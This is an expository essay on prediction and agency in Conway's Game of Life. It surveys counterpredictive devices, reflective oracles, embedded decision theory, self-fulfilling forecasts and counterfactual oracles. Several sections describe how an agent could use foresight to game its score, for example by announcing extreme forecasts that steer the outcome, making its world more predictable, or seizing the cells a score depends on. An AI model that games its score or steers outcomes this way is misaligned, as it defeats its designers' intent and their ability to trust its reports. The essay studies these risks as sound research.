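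Now suppose the agent opens the left gate with probability *p*, using a source of chance that the circuit can't foresee. The circuit's best strategy is to forecast the likelier gate every time, so the agent's average score per round is

the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*

The agent does best at *p* = 1/2, where it wins half the rounds. In this world, an agent that in effect tosses a coin does better than any agent the circuit can predict. If rewards didn't depend on predictions of the agent's actions, some fixed plan would always do at least as well as tossing a coin.

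Life has no chance events, so the agent needs something that this particular circuit cannot predict. It could base its choice on a stream of gliders that arrives from the far side of the grid after the circuit has made its prediction, or on a calculation that takes too long for the circuit to copy. The agent would lose its advantage if the circuit had a sensor further up the stream or a faster way to do the calculation.

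### Forecasts that escape the limits

The proofs rule out a predictor that gets everything right, but Wolpert also proves that for any single quantity Γ, some device can infer it. This doesn't guarantee that anyone could build the device, since an inference device is just a pair of mathematical functions. A pattern of cells would still have to get the information and finish the calculation in time.

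A device can't use its display to correctly answer the question "Will this display show no?", but a second display that always shows the opposite of the first will show the right answer. The enlarged device still can't use the second display to correctly answer "Will the second display show no?" Neither limit stops the agent from forecasting a glider's path or the contents of a register.

Rummens (2022), in *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, notes that an embedded predictor may know what a counterpredictive device will do and store the correct answer in its memory. It fails only when it has to reveal that answer to the device.

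An agent gaming its score usually doesn't need to announce its forecasts. Suppose it gets a point whenever a ship leaves the "not" gate. It can leave a gap in the incoming stream, privately forecast that a ship will come out, and be right every time, even though the same gate makes an honest public forecast impossible. A designer therefore can't rely on counterpredictive devices to stop an agent from using its foresight, unless the score depends on the announced forecast.

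Rummens warns that secret forecasts aren't completely safe either. To use a forecast, the agent has to act on it, and the target may detect the action and respond. For example, if an agent moves a barrier into the path of a rival's next shot, the rival may notice the barrier and aim elsewhere, but a glider already on its way can't react to it.

Rummens and Cuypers explain everyday predictions in a similar way. Astronomers can predict Jupiter's position because their calculations have almost no effect on its orbit. The effect is never exactly zero, though, because gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range. To remove it, a predictor would need what Popper called a "one-way membrane", which lets information in and nothing out. Rummens and Cuypers hold that such a membrane is physically impossible.

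In Life, an agent 500 cells away from a glider gun cannot affect the gun for 500 steps, however much the agent computes. If the agent absorbs the gun's gliders without sending anything back, information flows only from the gun to the agent. The agent can then forecast the rest of the stream without the forecast changing it.

### What does the paradox show about determinism?

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael 2019) treats the puzzle as one about causes. Ismael calls a part of the world that can predict all future events from its knowledge of the past a "natural oracle". If a natural oracle told a counterpredictive device what it was going to do, information that fixes an event would reach a mechanism able to prevent that event. Ismael compares this to a rocket that fires a probe into its own past only if it has not already detected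 the probe's return.

Ismael's solution is that determinism doesn't imply that natural oracles are possible. In a Newtonian world, a list of past facts fixes the next event only if the list is complete, because anything missing from it could interfere. No part of the world can establish that such a list is complete. In special relativity, as on an unbounded Life grid, some of the facts needed to fix an event always lie outside the predictor's past light cone.

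Dorst objects in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* that some worlds may have no such barrier. On a Life-like grid with clearly marked edges, an agent might travel around, record each cell's state at one time or another, and work out the complete state at one past moment. The storage limits described earlier would prevent this on a crowded grid, but perhaps not on one with a short description.

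Dorst also has a stronger objection, which is that limits on knowledge don't explain why the agent's forecast fails. An agent that cannot *know* the complete state might still guess it correctly. If it then applied the right laws without making a mistake, its forecast should be right, yet the device would still prove it wrong.

Dorst explains this with Humeanism, the view that laws of nature summarise everything that ever happens and do not make anything happen. The device's behaviour, which makes the forecast false, is one of the events the laws summarise. So an agent that derived the forecast from what it took to be the laws must have been wrong about them. Dorst accepts that this explanation also requires that the future doesn't yet exist, and that this is hard to reconcile with some of our best physics.

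This explanation doesn't fit a designed grid very well, since the designer chose the rule and can tell the agent what it is. The problem is more likely to lie in the calculation. To work out what the device will do, the agent first has to work out its own announcement, but that announcement is supposed to be the result of the calculation. Ismael also points out that every route from the data to the device's action goes through the prediction. Even if the agent has the right rule and guesses the starting grid correctly, it still cannot use them to produce a correct forecast and give it to the device.

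Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, argue that there is no need to rule out natural oracles. They imagine a being that receives information from the future without calculating anything. It still cannot correctly tell a counterpredictive device what the device will do. Neither this case nor their everyday example assumes determinism. In the everyday example, someone correctly predicts that you will have eggs for breakfast, and you skip the eggs because you heard the prediction. A correct prediction that turns out false is a contradiction, whatever the laws of nature are. When we judge an agent on a grid, this contradiction is enough to explain the failure.

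Takács goes much further, concluding that the paradox refutes "scientific determinism" and that no physical agent can predict its own future states. But Takács's definition of scientific determinism includes predictability, and the argument refutes at most that part. A Life grid with a "not" gate is still deterministic. The claim about self-prediction is also too broad, because an agent that knows its gun fires every 30 steps can correctly predict its next shot.

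Takács bases the claim about self-prediction on MacKay's idea that learning of a forecast changes an agent's state. But the new state may still lead to the same action, and some forecasts remain true after the world reacts to them. The argument therefore shows that an agent's forecast about itself can fail, but not that every such forecast must fail.

Takács also presents an argument by Victor Gijsbers, who traces the paradox to the halting problem. If a system can run a predictor's procedure and then do the opposite, that procedure will fail even if someone outside the world uses it. The argument applies only to questions without a deadline, because a person with a laptop can settle a question about step 1,000 by simulating the grid up to that step. A pattern on the grid can't defeat this method, because it would have to finish the same simulation, including its own part in it, before step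 1,000. Rummens likewise replies that undecidability isn't behind every example of the paradox. For instance, everyone can work out exactly what will happen in the case with the default prediction.

### Can an agent compute how far ahead it can predict?

An agent that must sometimes be wrong would benefit from knowing when to stop trusting its forecasts. Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, claims that no agent can compute this limit in general. The argument combines Gödel's theorem with chaos, the tendency of small errors to grow exponentially. In a chaotic system, if the agent measures the starting state with error ε, its forecast error after time *t* is at least

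*C* · ε · e^(λ*t*)

where *C* is a constant and λ, the Lyapunov exponent, measures how fast errors grow. If the agent can tolerate an error of at most δ, its forecasts are useful until about

*T* = (1/λ) · ln(δ / (*C*ε))

For example, with λ = 0.5, *C* = 1, δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.000001, the agent can predict about 23 steps ahead. Measuring a thousand times more precisely adds only about 14 steps.

This part is standard. The new claim is that an agent with a consistent, computable method of reasoning cannot compute its own maximum prediction horizon for arbitrary chaotic environments. Ganguly supports this with a "proof sketch" that omits the most important step. Ganguly states that the problem "relates to" the halting problem but never shows how to turn a given program into an environment whose prediction horizon would reveal whether the program halts. The sketch also relies on Gödel's second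 incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. That doesn't by itself show that the system cannot determine how accurate its forecasts are.

An agent that knows λ, *C*, δ and ε can use the formula to calculate *T*, which gives it an upper limit on its horizon. So the claim can at most rule out a single method that finds the exact horizon in every environment.

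For Life, the missing step can be supplied without chaos. Imagine an agent that always forecasts that a certain cell will stay dead, while a computer built on the same unbounded grid brings that cell to life if and only if a given program halts. The agent's forecasts are always correct if the program never halts, and otherwise they fail at some step. A general method for computing the agent's horizon would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists.

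Like other undecidability results, this one doesn't apply to a closed grid or to a score with a deadline. The kind of chaos in Ganguly's formula doesn't have to affect an agent in Life either, because each cell has only two states, which the agent can record without rounding error.

Ganguly also suggests that the errors language models make in long chains of reasoning may reflect a finite prediction horizon, but offers this as an illustration and reports no experiment. An agent on a grid can get a more practical estimate of its horizon by recording its forecasts and checking how often they were right at each lead time. This record cannot guarantee that the next forecast will be right, but the agent may not need a guarantee to game its score.

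## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast that affects what it predicts can make itself true as well as false. In the earlier example, the agent sent a ship for "yes" or left a gap for "no", and a "not" gate made both answers wrong. Now suppose there is no gate, and the question is whether a ship will reach the far end of the path. A ship arrives if the agent sends one and none arrives if it leaves a gap, so either answer is correct.

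A yes-or-no event can respond to a forecast in only four ways. A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after the world has reacted to it.

| Response | After "no" | After "yes" | Fixed points | Example in Life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always no | No | No | One: "no" | A ship appears in an empty region that no signal can reach in time |
| Always yes | Yes | Yes | One: "yes" | A distant gun fires its next glider |
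| Agree | No | Yes | Two | A ship reaches the end of the path the agent uses for its answer |
| Disagree | Yes | No | None | A ship leaves the "not" gate |

Only the first two rows test the agent's foresight. Whatever the agent knows, it gets full marks in the "agree" row and none in the "disagree" row. A designer outside the grid can tell which row a question belongs to by running the grid twice, once with each answer forced.

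Questions with more possible answers behave the same way. If there are *n* answers, there are *n*ⁿ possible responses, and (*n* − 1)ⁿ of them have no fixed point. With ten answers, that is about 35% of the responses. The average number of fixed points per response is exactly one for every *n*, so responses with several fixed points balance those with none.

### Random answers and reflective oracles

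Chance can restore a consistent forecast in the "disagree" row. Suppose the agent answers "yes" with probability *q*. The event then happens with probability 1 − *q*. For *q* to be the correct probability of the event as well, it must satisfy

*q* = 1 − *q*

so *q* is 1/2. Each single answer is still wrong, because the gate still does the opposite. Only the probability is right.

This works because the gate receives one randomly chosen answer rather than the number *q*. Suppose instead that the agent announces *q* itself, and a device makes the event certain if *q* is below 1/2 and impossible otherwise. No announcement is then correct, because the event's probability jumps from 1 to 0 at *q* = 1/2 and never equals *q*. If the probability changes continuously with *q*, there is always a fixed point, where the announced probability is correct. A graph of the event's probability against *q*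 starts on or above the diagonal at 0 and ends on or below it at 1, so a continuous graph must meet the diagonal somewhere.

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) extended this solution to programs that predict one another. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary component that answers questions a program cannot answer itself. The standard example reports whether any ordinary program will halt, but a program that uses it still cannot predict every other program that uses it. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle.

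Each question names a program *M*, which outputs 0 or 1, and a threshold *p*. The answer depends on the probability that *M* outputs 1:

- If the probability is above *p*, the oracle returns 1.
- If it is below *p*, the oracle returns 0.
- If it is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

Now suppose *M* queries the oracle about itself with a threshold of 1/2 and outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1 with probability *q*, *M* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. If *q* is below 1/2, *M* outputs 1 more than half the time, so the oracle must always return 1, which is a contradiction. If *q* is above 1/2, the oracle must always return 0, which is also a contradiction. So *q* must be 1/2, where the third rule allows a random answer. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can satisfy these rules for all such programs at once.

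The result applies to Matching Pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Two deterministic programs cannot both predict each other and play to win, since whichever one was about to lose would switch. With a reflective oracle, each program can compare its expected winnings from heads and tails, and both end up choosing at random with equal odds. This is the game's Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own. The agent that had to open a left or right gate against a predicting circuit also did best by choosing each gate with probability 1/2.

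The rules don't always determine the oracle's answer. Suppose a program queries the oracle about itself with a threshold of 1/2 and outputs whatever the oracle returns, as in the "agree" row. The oracle can consistently return 1 always, never or exactly half the time. Two agents using different reflective oracles could therefore expect different outcomes. The theory avoids this by assuming that all players share one oracle, an assumption that *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) describes as hard to justify.

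No pattern in Life has a reflective oracle. Fallenstein and colleagues imagine an agent in a cellular automaton whose rule involves chance and uses the oracle, but Life's rule does neither. The nearest substitute is a program that keeps revising its guesses at the oracle's values. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, which means that such guesses eventually settle on the right values. An agent that needs its forecast by step 900 could run this program, but it couldn't tell whether the guesses had settled by then.

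### When the agent forecasts its own choice

An agent that predicts its own action can produce a fixed point inside its own reasoning. In the five-and-ten problem from the first section, the agent searches for proofs about what each choice pays. It takes the five dollars because it can prove the statement *P*, "if it takes five it gets five, and if it takes ten it gets nothing". Löb's theorem guarantees that the proof exists. With □ for "it is provable that", the theorem is

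□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

An agent that believes taking ten yields nothing will take five, so it never sees what taking ten yields. The correct belief would also be stable, since an agent that held it would take ten and receive ten. The agent's design determines which belief it ends up with.

In one of the repairs Demski and Garrabrant examine, the agent searches for short proofs first and acts on the first complete comparison it finds. In this simple world, the shortest proof is the straightforward one, so the agent takes ten. But if the designer replaces the world with a more complicated one that behaves the same way, the straightforward proof gets longer while the misleading one hardly changes, and the agent may find the misleading one first.

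Another repair is to make the agent slightly unsure what it will do. This prevents division by zero when it considers an action it would otherwise be certain not to take, but its expectations can still be badly wrong. Suppose an agent almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly, because its circuits are damaged in every case it can imagine where it goes right. On a Life grid, a stray glider in the agent's memory could do the same damage.

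The agent learns more if it sometimes actually takes the other action. A rule can ensure this by making the agent switch whenever it becomes too sure of its choice. Over many similar rounds, the agent finds out what score it gets for choosing ten. The method fails if the agent can foresee when it will switch, since it may treat those rounds as a special case and learn nothing about ordinary ones. In Life, the switch would have to depend on something the agent does not forecast, such as debris arriving from far away.

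An agent can draw the wrong conclusion even from an honest experiment. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent applying for a job as a security guard, whose interviewer can read its source code. If the agent steals only as a rare, random experiment, it might go unpunished, because the interviewer can't predict the theft or treats it as a one-off. But the interviewer would reject an agent with a policy of stealing. The experiment shows only what happens after an unpredictable theft, while the agent needs to know what would happen if stealing were its policy.

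These cases show why an agent may need to leave its own choice open while it decides. The world's rule already determines the choice, but the agent has to compare its options without using that fact as a premise, because if it first derives which move it will make, it has nothing left to compare.

Fallenstein and colleagues keep the choice open by changing the question. Their agent asks what would happen if something replaced the output of its decision circuit with "five" or "ten" and left everything else alone. The designer did much the same earlier by changing a few cells so that a gun would never fire. With payoffs scaled so that ten dollars counts as 1 and five as 0.5, the agent considers a program that outputs 1 with probability

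(1 − 0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. The answer is yes, so the agent takes ten. It could do this calculation without an oracle, but it needs one when the payoffs depend on other agents that are reasoning about it, because they would otherwise have to simulate each other endlessly.

The method requires a clear boundary between the decision circuit and everything else. Demski and Garrabrant point out that drawing this boundary is most of the work, and that a person who sets up the problem from outside has already done it. A second copy of the agent in the world also causes a problem, because replacing one output leaves the copy's output unchanged.

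### A version of AIXI that predicts its own actions

AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent, treats its actions as inputs from outside the world it models. Wyeth and Hutter study a version called joint AIXI, which predicts a single sequence of its actions, observations and rewards. It starts from the universal distribution, which mixes all hypotheses that a program can approximate from below and gives more weight to simpler ones. After each action, weight shifts towards the hypotheses that predicted it, so the agent's behaviour becomes evidence about the world.

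Wyeth and Hutter prove that this can go wrong even in a very simple world, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and its next percept is a copy of that output. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match the action, although every earlier one has. The probability it assigns to the whole run of matching percepts shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer, whereas for ordinary AIXI's predictor that probability always stays above some fixed positive number.

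The failure depends on a sequence of actions that an adversary picks and no ordinary program could generate. Joint AIXI is itself uncomputable, so it might still produce such a sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it ever does. They have shown that the usual guarantee fails, but not that the agent would perform badly when it chooses its own actions.

Rescaling the predictor's probabilities recovers much of what was lost. The probabilities in the universal distribution can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. If the predictor rescales them at every step so that they add up to 1, the probability it gives to the correct next percept approaches 1 in any deterministic world with a computable rule, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter think this result probably doesn't extend to worlds that involve chance, but the question is open.

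Life is deterministic, so the positive result would apply to an agent that received clean inputs from a Life grid with a computable starting state. But the result doesn't limit how long the predictions can take to become good, and the agent would still need uncomputable hardware outside the grid. Wyeth and Hutter are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, which uses a reflective oracle and can therefore include agents like itself among its hypotheses. A program can approximate reflective AIXI better and better over time, but the theory still assumes unlimited computing power.

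### Acting as if an action picked the universe

Meulemans and colleagues describe agents for which each hypothesis describes a whole universe, including the agent itself. The agent updates its beliefs after every action and every percept, so it learns about itself the same way it learns about its surroundings.

The theory relies on two conditions. The first, called a grain of truth, is that the agent gives some positive weight to the universe it inhabits, including itself. Its predictions then converge on the correct ones, even for its own behaviour and for other agents that are predicting it. The second, called a grain of uncertainty, is that the agent gives every possible history a probability above zero, whatever actions that history contains. Including one completely random universe among the hypotheses guarantees this. The agent can then calculate what would follow from any action without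 dividing by zero.

If all the universes are deterministic, the agent evaluates an action by excluding every universe in which it does something else. It then averages the value of the remaining universes, weighted by how likely it thinks they are, and takes the action with the highest average. Meulemans and colleagues describe such agents as acting *as if* their actions decide which universe they live in, although the actual universe is the same one all along.

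A symmetrical Life grid shows when this way of thinking helps. Life's rule treats left and right alike, so a grid that starts as its own mirror image stays that way. Two mirror-image agents on such a grid must always make mirror-image moves at the same step. Suppose each gets 3 points if both hold fire and 1 point if both fire. If only one fires, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

An agent that imagines changing only its own output will fire, because firing scores more whatever the other agent does. Both agents then get 1 point. An agent that rules out whole universes will hold fire if it knows about the symmetry. When it rules out every universe in which it fires, it also rules out every universe in which its twin fires, so it compares 3 points for both holding fire with 1 point for both firing. These are the only possible outcomes, since the agents cannot make different moves on this grid.

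This is a version of the Twin Prisoner's Dilemma, which Meulemans and colleagues use to show how their agents can cooperate where agents following standard game theory would betray each other. They also prove that an agent that favours simple universes will always see some connection between its own behaviour and its surroundings, roughly because a universe containing two copies of one program has a shorter description than one containing two unrelated programs.

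The same reasoning can also trap an agent. In the five-and-ten choice, suppose the agent gives 99.9% of its belief to universes in which it takes five and gets five, and almost all the rest to universes in which it takes ten and gets nothing. To evaluate taking ten, it rules out the universes where it takes five, so ten looks nearly worthless. It takes five, gets five and becomes more confident. All its predictions come true, but it never learns what ten pays.

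Meulemans and colleagues call these dogmatic beliefs. They prove that for any deterministic behaviour in any environment, there is some set of beliefs that makes that behaviour look best and that the evidence never contradicts. So a little uncertainty gives an untested action a definite expected value, but doesn't make that value accurate. Trying more actions would help, but a pattern in Life that tests every move may eventually test one that destroys it.

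The theory has two versions, which assume different hypothetical oracles. The first uses a reflective oracle. The second uses an oracle that answers questions about the agent's own predictor, such as whether the predictor gives the next bit a probability above *p*. Meulemans and colleagues call this predictor the reflective universal inductor.

| Theory | What the agent must have | Main restriction |
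|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI (Wyeth and Hutter) | The universal distribution and exact planning | Its own behaviour is not among its hypotheses |
| First version (Meulemans and colleagues) | A reflective oracle and unlimited planning | The oracle decides arbitrarily what to predict for programs that never finish |
| Second version (Meulemans and colleagues) | An oracle for its own predictor | It can ask only a limited number of questions per output bit and plan a finite number of steps ahead, and all agents must start with the same beliefs |

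None of these agents fits on a Life grid. The proofs show that a predictor can be consistent about a world that contains it, but not how to build one from gliders and gates. Meulemans and colleagues suggest a practical counterpart, a neural network trained on data from agents that predict one another. The network always returns an answer because it doesn't simulate the endless chain of mutual predictions, but the answer may be wrong.

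### What a score for correct predictions rewards

A common way to score an agent's forecasts for accuracy is to deduct the squared error. If the agent announces probability *p*, it loses (1 − *p*)² points when the event happens and *p*² when it doesn't. As long as the forecast has no effect on the event, the agent does best by announcing the probability it believes. Demski and Garrabrant use this rule in a card game for that reason.

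The rule stops working as intended when the world listens. Suppose that after an announcement of *p*, the event happens with probability

*f*(*p*) = 0.1 + 0.8*p*

The only fixed point is 0.5. If the agent announces 0.5, the event happens half the time, and the average penalty is 0.25. If it announces 1, the event happens 90% of the time, and the average penalty is 0.1. Announcing 1 therefore scores better, even though it is less honest, because the agent claims certainty about an event that fails to happen one time in ten. Announcing 0 also gives an average penalty of 0.1, but the event then happens only 10% of the time. An agent that minimises its penalty can therefore make the event either likely or unlikely, and the rule gives it no reason to prefer the result the designer would want.

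Whether the agent exploits this depends on how the designer produced it. Suppose a learning procedure moves each forecast to the frequency observed after the last one. Starting from 0.9, it goes to 0.82, then 0.756, then about 0.705, and settles near the honest value of 0.5. If the designer instead tries out many patterns and keeps the one with the lowest total penalty, that pattern will announce 0 or 1. The search keeps it because its forecasts make the outcomes they predict more likely, which doesn't require the pattern to have a plan to influence anything.

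In the "agree" row, both answers are correct, so they earn the same score on that question, but they can lead to different scores on later ones. Suppose "yes" starts a gun that fires every 30 steps, while "no" releases an R-pentomino that throws debris across the area for a thousand steps. If the agent would answer 99 of the next 100 questions correctly after "yes" and only 55 after "no", then "yes" earns it 44 more points. The agent would gain from answering "yes" even if the gun's gliders would wreck the patch the designer wanted to protect. It could even gain from answering this question wrong if that made later ones easier.

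In Abram Demski's short story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), people consult a machine for predictions. They act on what they read, so the predictions help cause what happens next, even if the designers think of the machine as a passive forecaster. A machine that is good at reducing its error could therefore end up making self-fulfilling prophecies or steering people towards a more predictable world.

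Demski and Garrabrant note that if an agent acts as predicted, a predictor can control it by choosing which of the consistent predictions to announce. But the agent also has some power, because its responses to possible predictions determine which ones are consistent. If it always does the opposite of what is predicted, the predictor has nothing accurate to announce. On a grid, a designer could protect an important gate from a forecaster by building the gate to ignore the forecast, which moves the question into one of the first two rows.

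### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed a different remedy in *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). Their "oracle" is an AI system that answers questions. In occasional rounds, a chance event hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic process later scores its accuracy against what happened. In all other rounds, people read and use the answer, but the system's score is fixed in advance.

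Let *h* be the probability that the answer stays hidden. The expected score for a round is then

*h* × (expected accuracy score when hidden) + (1 − *h*) × (a constant)

Only the first term depends on the answer, and it covers the rounds in which nobody reads the answer. The system therefore does best by predicting what will happen if its answer goes unread. Armstrong and O'Rorke call such a system a counterfactual oracle, because in most rounds its answer describes a situation that doesn't occur.

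The method removes the reward for self-fulfilling forecasts, but the system now predicts what would happen if no forecast arrived. If the event in the last example has a probability of 0.3 in that case, the system announces 0.3. When people read this, the event happens with probability 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.34, so the forecast is slightly off. The gap could be much larger in other cases. Still, readers often want to know what would happen without the forecast. For example, a warning that a glider will hit the protected patch if nobody acts is most useful when somebody acts and the glider misses.

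Building this on a Life grid would be difficult. Life has no chance events, so the designer would need to choose which answers to hide using a signal that the agent can neither predict nor influence. If the agent could tell which answers would be hidden, it would have no reason to make the others accurate, and those are the only ones anyone uses. Even when an answer is hidden, the calculation behind it can affect the event, because that calculation consists of moving gliders. The score must also cover one round at a time. Otherwise the agent could use an answer that people read today to make tomorrow's hidden question easier.

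### Rewarding behaviour that is complex but learnable

A designer could also try to stop the agent from making its world dull by paying less for easy predictions. The score that Lewandowski and colleagues call interactivity does this. Let *K*(*x*) be the length of the shortest program that outputs *x* and halts, and let *K*(*x* | *y*) be the length of the shortest program that does so when it receives *y* as input. For an agent's inputs and outputs over some period,

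interactivity = *K*(future) − *K*(future | past)

The score is high only if the future is complicated on its own but easy to derive from the past. A thousand steps of watching an empty cell score almost nothing, because a short program can produce them even without the past. A thousand random bits unrelated to the past also score almost nothing, because knowing the past doesn't shorten the program needed to produce them.

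An agent that has already output 1,000 random-looking bits can score well under this definition by repeating them. Its future then takes about 1,000 bits to describe without the past, but only a short copying instruction with it. The agent needs enough memory to store the bits, which is consistent with the proof by Lewandowski and colleagues that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity. But most people wouldn't call this replay adapting, and Lewandowski and colleagues themselves present the link between interactivity and adaptability as a speculative thesis.

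In a deterministic world, the length of the world's description sets a second limit on an agent's interactivity. Suppose a 5,000-bit program can generate the whole starting grid, including the agent. Another program can then reproduce anything the agent later does by running the grid forward. It needs only those 5,000 bits, Life's rule, the agent's location and the relevant step numbers. The agent's interactivity therefore cannot be much more than 5,000 bits, however inventive its behaviour looks over a million steps.

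No program can calculate *K* in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues replace it with the agent's own prediction errors. The agent has a predictor that estimates a weighted sum of its future inputs and outputs, with less weight on later ones. One copy of the predictor is frozen and another keeps learning. The score is the frozen copy's total squared error minus the learning copy's. If the totals are 4 and 1.5, the agent scores 2.5. An empty cell gives both copies no error, and pure noise gives both about the same error, so the score is low in both cases.

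To keep scoring, the agent must keep producing behaviour that it can learn but hasn't learned yet. If its predictor stops changing, the two copies are identical and the score is zero. If only its behaviour stops changing, the predictor can eventually learn to predict it, and the score falls. Lewandowski and colleagues therefore prove that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

They tested this with an agent that had no surroundings and observed only its own actions. A simple linear predictor tried to forecast those actions, which were chosen by a neural network with several layers. In one version the layers were linear, so the network could only add and rescale its inputs before a final step that kept the output within bounds. The other version used ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero and let a network represent far more complicated functions.

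The linear network maintained its score, while the ReLU network's score collapsed. The linear network's actions formed a wave that kept changing shape. A fixed linear predictor could predict a short stretch of the wave, but only a predictor that kept learning could predict all of it. The ReLU network's actions had no predictable structure. Widening the linear network raised its score slightly. Adding layers raised the score much more but also made it fluctuate more. Lewandowski and colleagues connect the collapse with loss of plasticity, the tendency of some networks to get worse at learning after long training.

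The more flexible network did worse, so the score measures something other than the range of functions a network can represent. But the linear network scored well by generating a signal for itself to learn. A pattern in Life could do the same by producing an ever-changing wave in a sealed corner of the grid and learning to predict it. The pattern would get a high score for continual learning even if it could not forecast gliders outside that corner.

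## How foresight can be turned into an undeserved score

A correct forecast doesn't raise the agent's score unless forecasting accuracy is part of the score. Otherwise, the agent has to act on the forecast, and its actions have to affect the cells that the score depends on. So the next question is how much of a grid a pattern can control.

### Can a small region decide what happens to a large one?

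Flint (2021) turned this into a puzzle in *Agency in Conway's Game of Life*. A designer sets the cells in a 10²⁰ by 10²⁰ square in one corner of a 10³⁰ by 10³⁰ Life grid. The other cells are set at random, and the designer can't see them beforehand. The goal is for the whole grid to look like a giant smiley face after 10⁶⁰ steps. Flint's control question is whether any starting pattern in the square can achieve this. The square covers only one part in 10²⁰ of the grid, but there is plenty of time, since a glider could cross the grid diagonally in about 4 × 10³⁰ steps.

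Taken literally, the answer is no, so Flint refined the question. Some Life patterns have no predecessor, so the result only has to come close to the target. The square has 2^(10⁴⁰) possible fillings and the grid has 2^(10⁶⁰) possible states, so most final states can't be reached. The target therefore needs a short description, as a smiley face has. Richard Kennaway, a reader, pointed out that the random part might happen to contain only a copy of the designer's square, rotated by 180 degrees in the opposite corner. The grid would then stay symmetric forever and could never form a smiley face, which lacks that symmetry. Another reader, Charlie Steiner, imagined a rival pattern built to draw a frown. Flint therefore requires success in only a share of random fillings, 99% in the main text and 1% in the appendix.

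One way to succeed would be to build an AI in the square. The essay's AI hypothesis is that this is essentially the only way, and that any pattern that comes to control a much larger region does it through perception, cognition and action that are ["recognizably AI-like"]. An exploding star affects a large region but doesn't count as controlling it, because it couldn't arrange the region into whatever simple shape someone chose.

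Several readers objected to the hypothesis. One, itaibn0, argued that it might take great intelligence to find a solution that is itself quite stupid. A random Life grid soon settles into what hobbyists call ash, a scattering of small stable and blinking objects. Ash looks much the same everywhere, so one method of clearing it would work everywhere, and the designer could build that method into the square. Another reader, Gurkenglas, sketched such a method: wall off the square, wait 10⁴⁰ steps for the chaos to settle, stir up the remains with gliders and repeat this 10¹⁰ times. That would take about 10⁵⁰ steps, well within the limit, but it depends on a wall that nobody knows how to build. Richard Ngo objected that anyone who could keep an AI running amid the randomness could probably also build something much simpler that draws the face. Flint replied that trees and bacteria also start small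 and grow in influence. Ngo took this as a sign that Flint was using "AI" in a very unusual way.

The objection from itaibn0 matters most for judging a score. If a fixed mechanism can control a large region, a pattern could take over the cells that a score depends on without predicting anything, because its designer did the thinking beforehand.

No one yet knows whether any mechanism can do this in Life. Oscar Cunningham, another commenter, slowly fired gliders at a field of ash along twenty adjacent lanes, hoping to carve a path through it. The ash piled up instead, and a reader who had tried the same thing recognised the result as a "stalagmite of ash". Clearing can also backfire, because removing an object that was absorbing a gun's gliders may let the whole stream through towards the agent. By October 2021, however, Dave Greene reported so much progress that a very slow face-drawing machine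 with a success rate above 99% seemed possible. Paul Christiano noted that the task is harder in our own physics, whose basic laws are reversible. Under such laws, different starting states always lead to different final states, so no machine can turn most random starts into nearly the same picture. This obstacle doesn't apply in Life, where many states can lead to one.

Empty space is much easier to control. *Building arbitrary Life patterns in 15 gliders* describes a design, completed in November 2022, in which 15 gliders build any pattern that gliders can build on an otherwise empty grid, leaving no debris. The gliders are identical, so their starting positions must encode the instructions. A few patterns still cannot be built this way. *Unique father problem* reports a stable pattern, found by Ilkka Törmä and Ville Salo in January 2022, that no machinery can build from scratch because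 every possible predecessor already contains its central part.

Getting an undeserved score is far easier for an agent than drawing the face. The agent needs to control only the few cells used to compute the score, rather than 10⁶⁰ cells, and the designer may have put those few right beside it.

### Measuring how well a pattern holds its course

*Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* defines two measures of control that don't require a boundary between the agent and its world. The agent and its surroundings are both patterns of cells. Placing the agent in some surroundings means replacing the cells there with the agent's cells and a border one cell wide.

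A pattern is *robust* for some result within a set of surroundings if the grid reaches that result from all of those surroundings. An eater is a small stable pattern that absorbs a glider arriving along the right path and then recovers its shape. It is robust for the result "only the eater is left" within the set of surroundings that contain just one such glider. A two-by-two block recovers if any one of its four cells dies, but if a single live cell appears against one of its sides, the block is gone four steps later.

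A pattern is *retargetable* if a small change can make it robustly reach a different result. Turning a glider gun by 90 degrees, for example, sends its gliders into a different quarter of the grid. A computer in Life is far more retargetable, since a new input can give it a new task. Vika and Kumar suspect that retargetability conflicts with robustness. If a small change can give a pattern a new goal, so can a stray glider that happens to make the same change.

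Both measures depend on the size of a set of surroundings or of a change, and Vika and Kumar leave open how to measure that size. Robustness alone also doesn't show that a pattern is an agent, because any finite pattern is robust against a few distant cells that die without affecting it.

The definitions help with scores because the result can be anything, including "the register reads 100". Testing a pattern on one grid shows only that it reaches this result in one set of surroundings. A robust pattern, which gets a high score whatever arrives from its surroundings, doesn't need to predict, so prediction matters only in surroundings where a fixed mechanism would fail.

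### Which worlds could learning agents steer?

In *Control of Cellular Automata by Moving Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Bagnoli, Sellami and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could control a cellular automaton without knowing its rule. Each agent moves over a two-dimensional grid, counts the live cells in a three-by-three square and can set the middle cell. Its goal is to bring the share of live cells on the whole grid to a target density.

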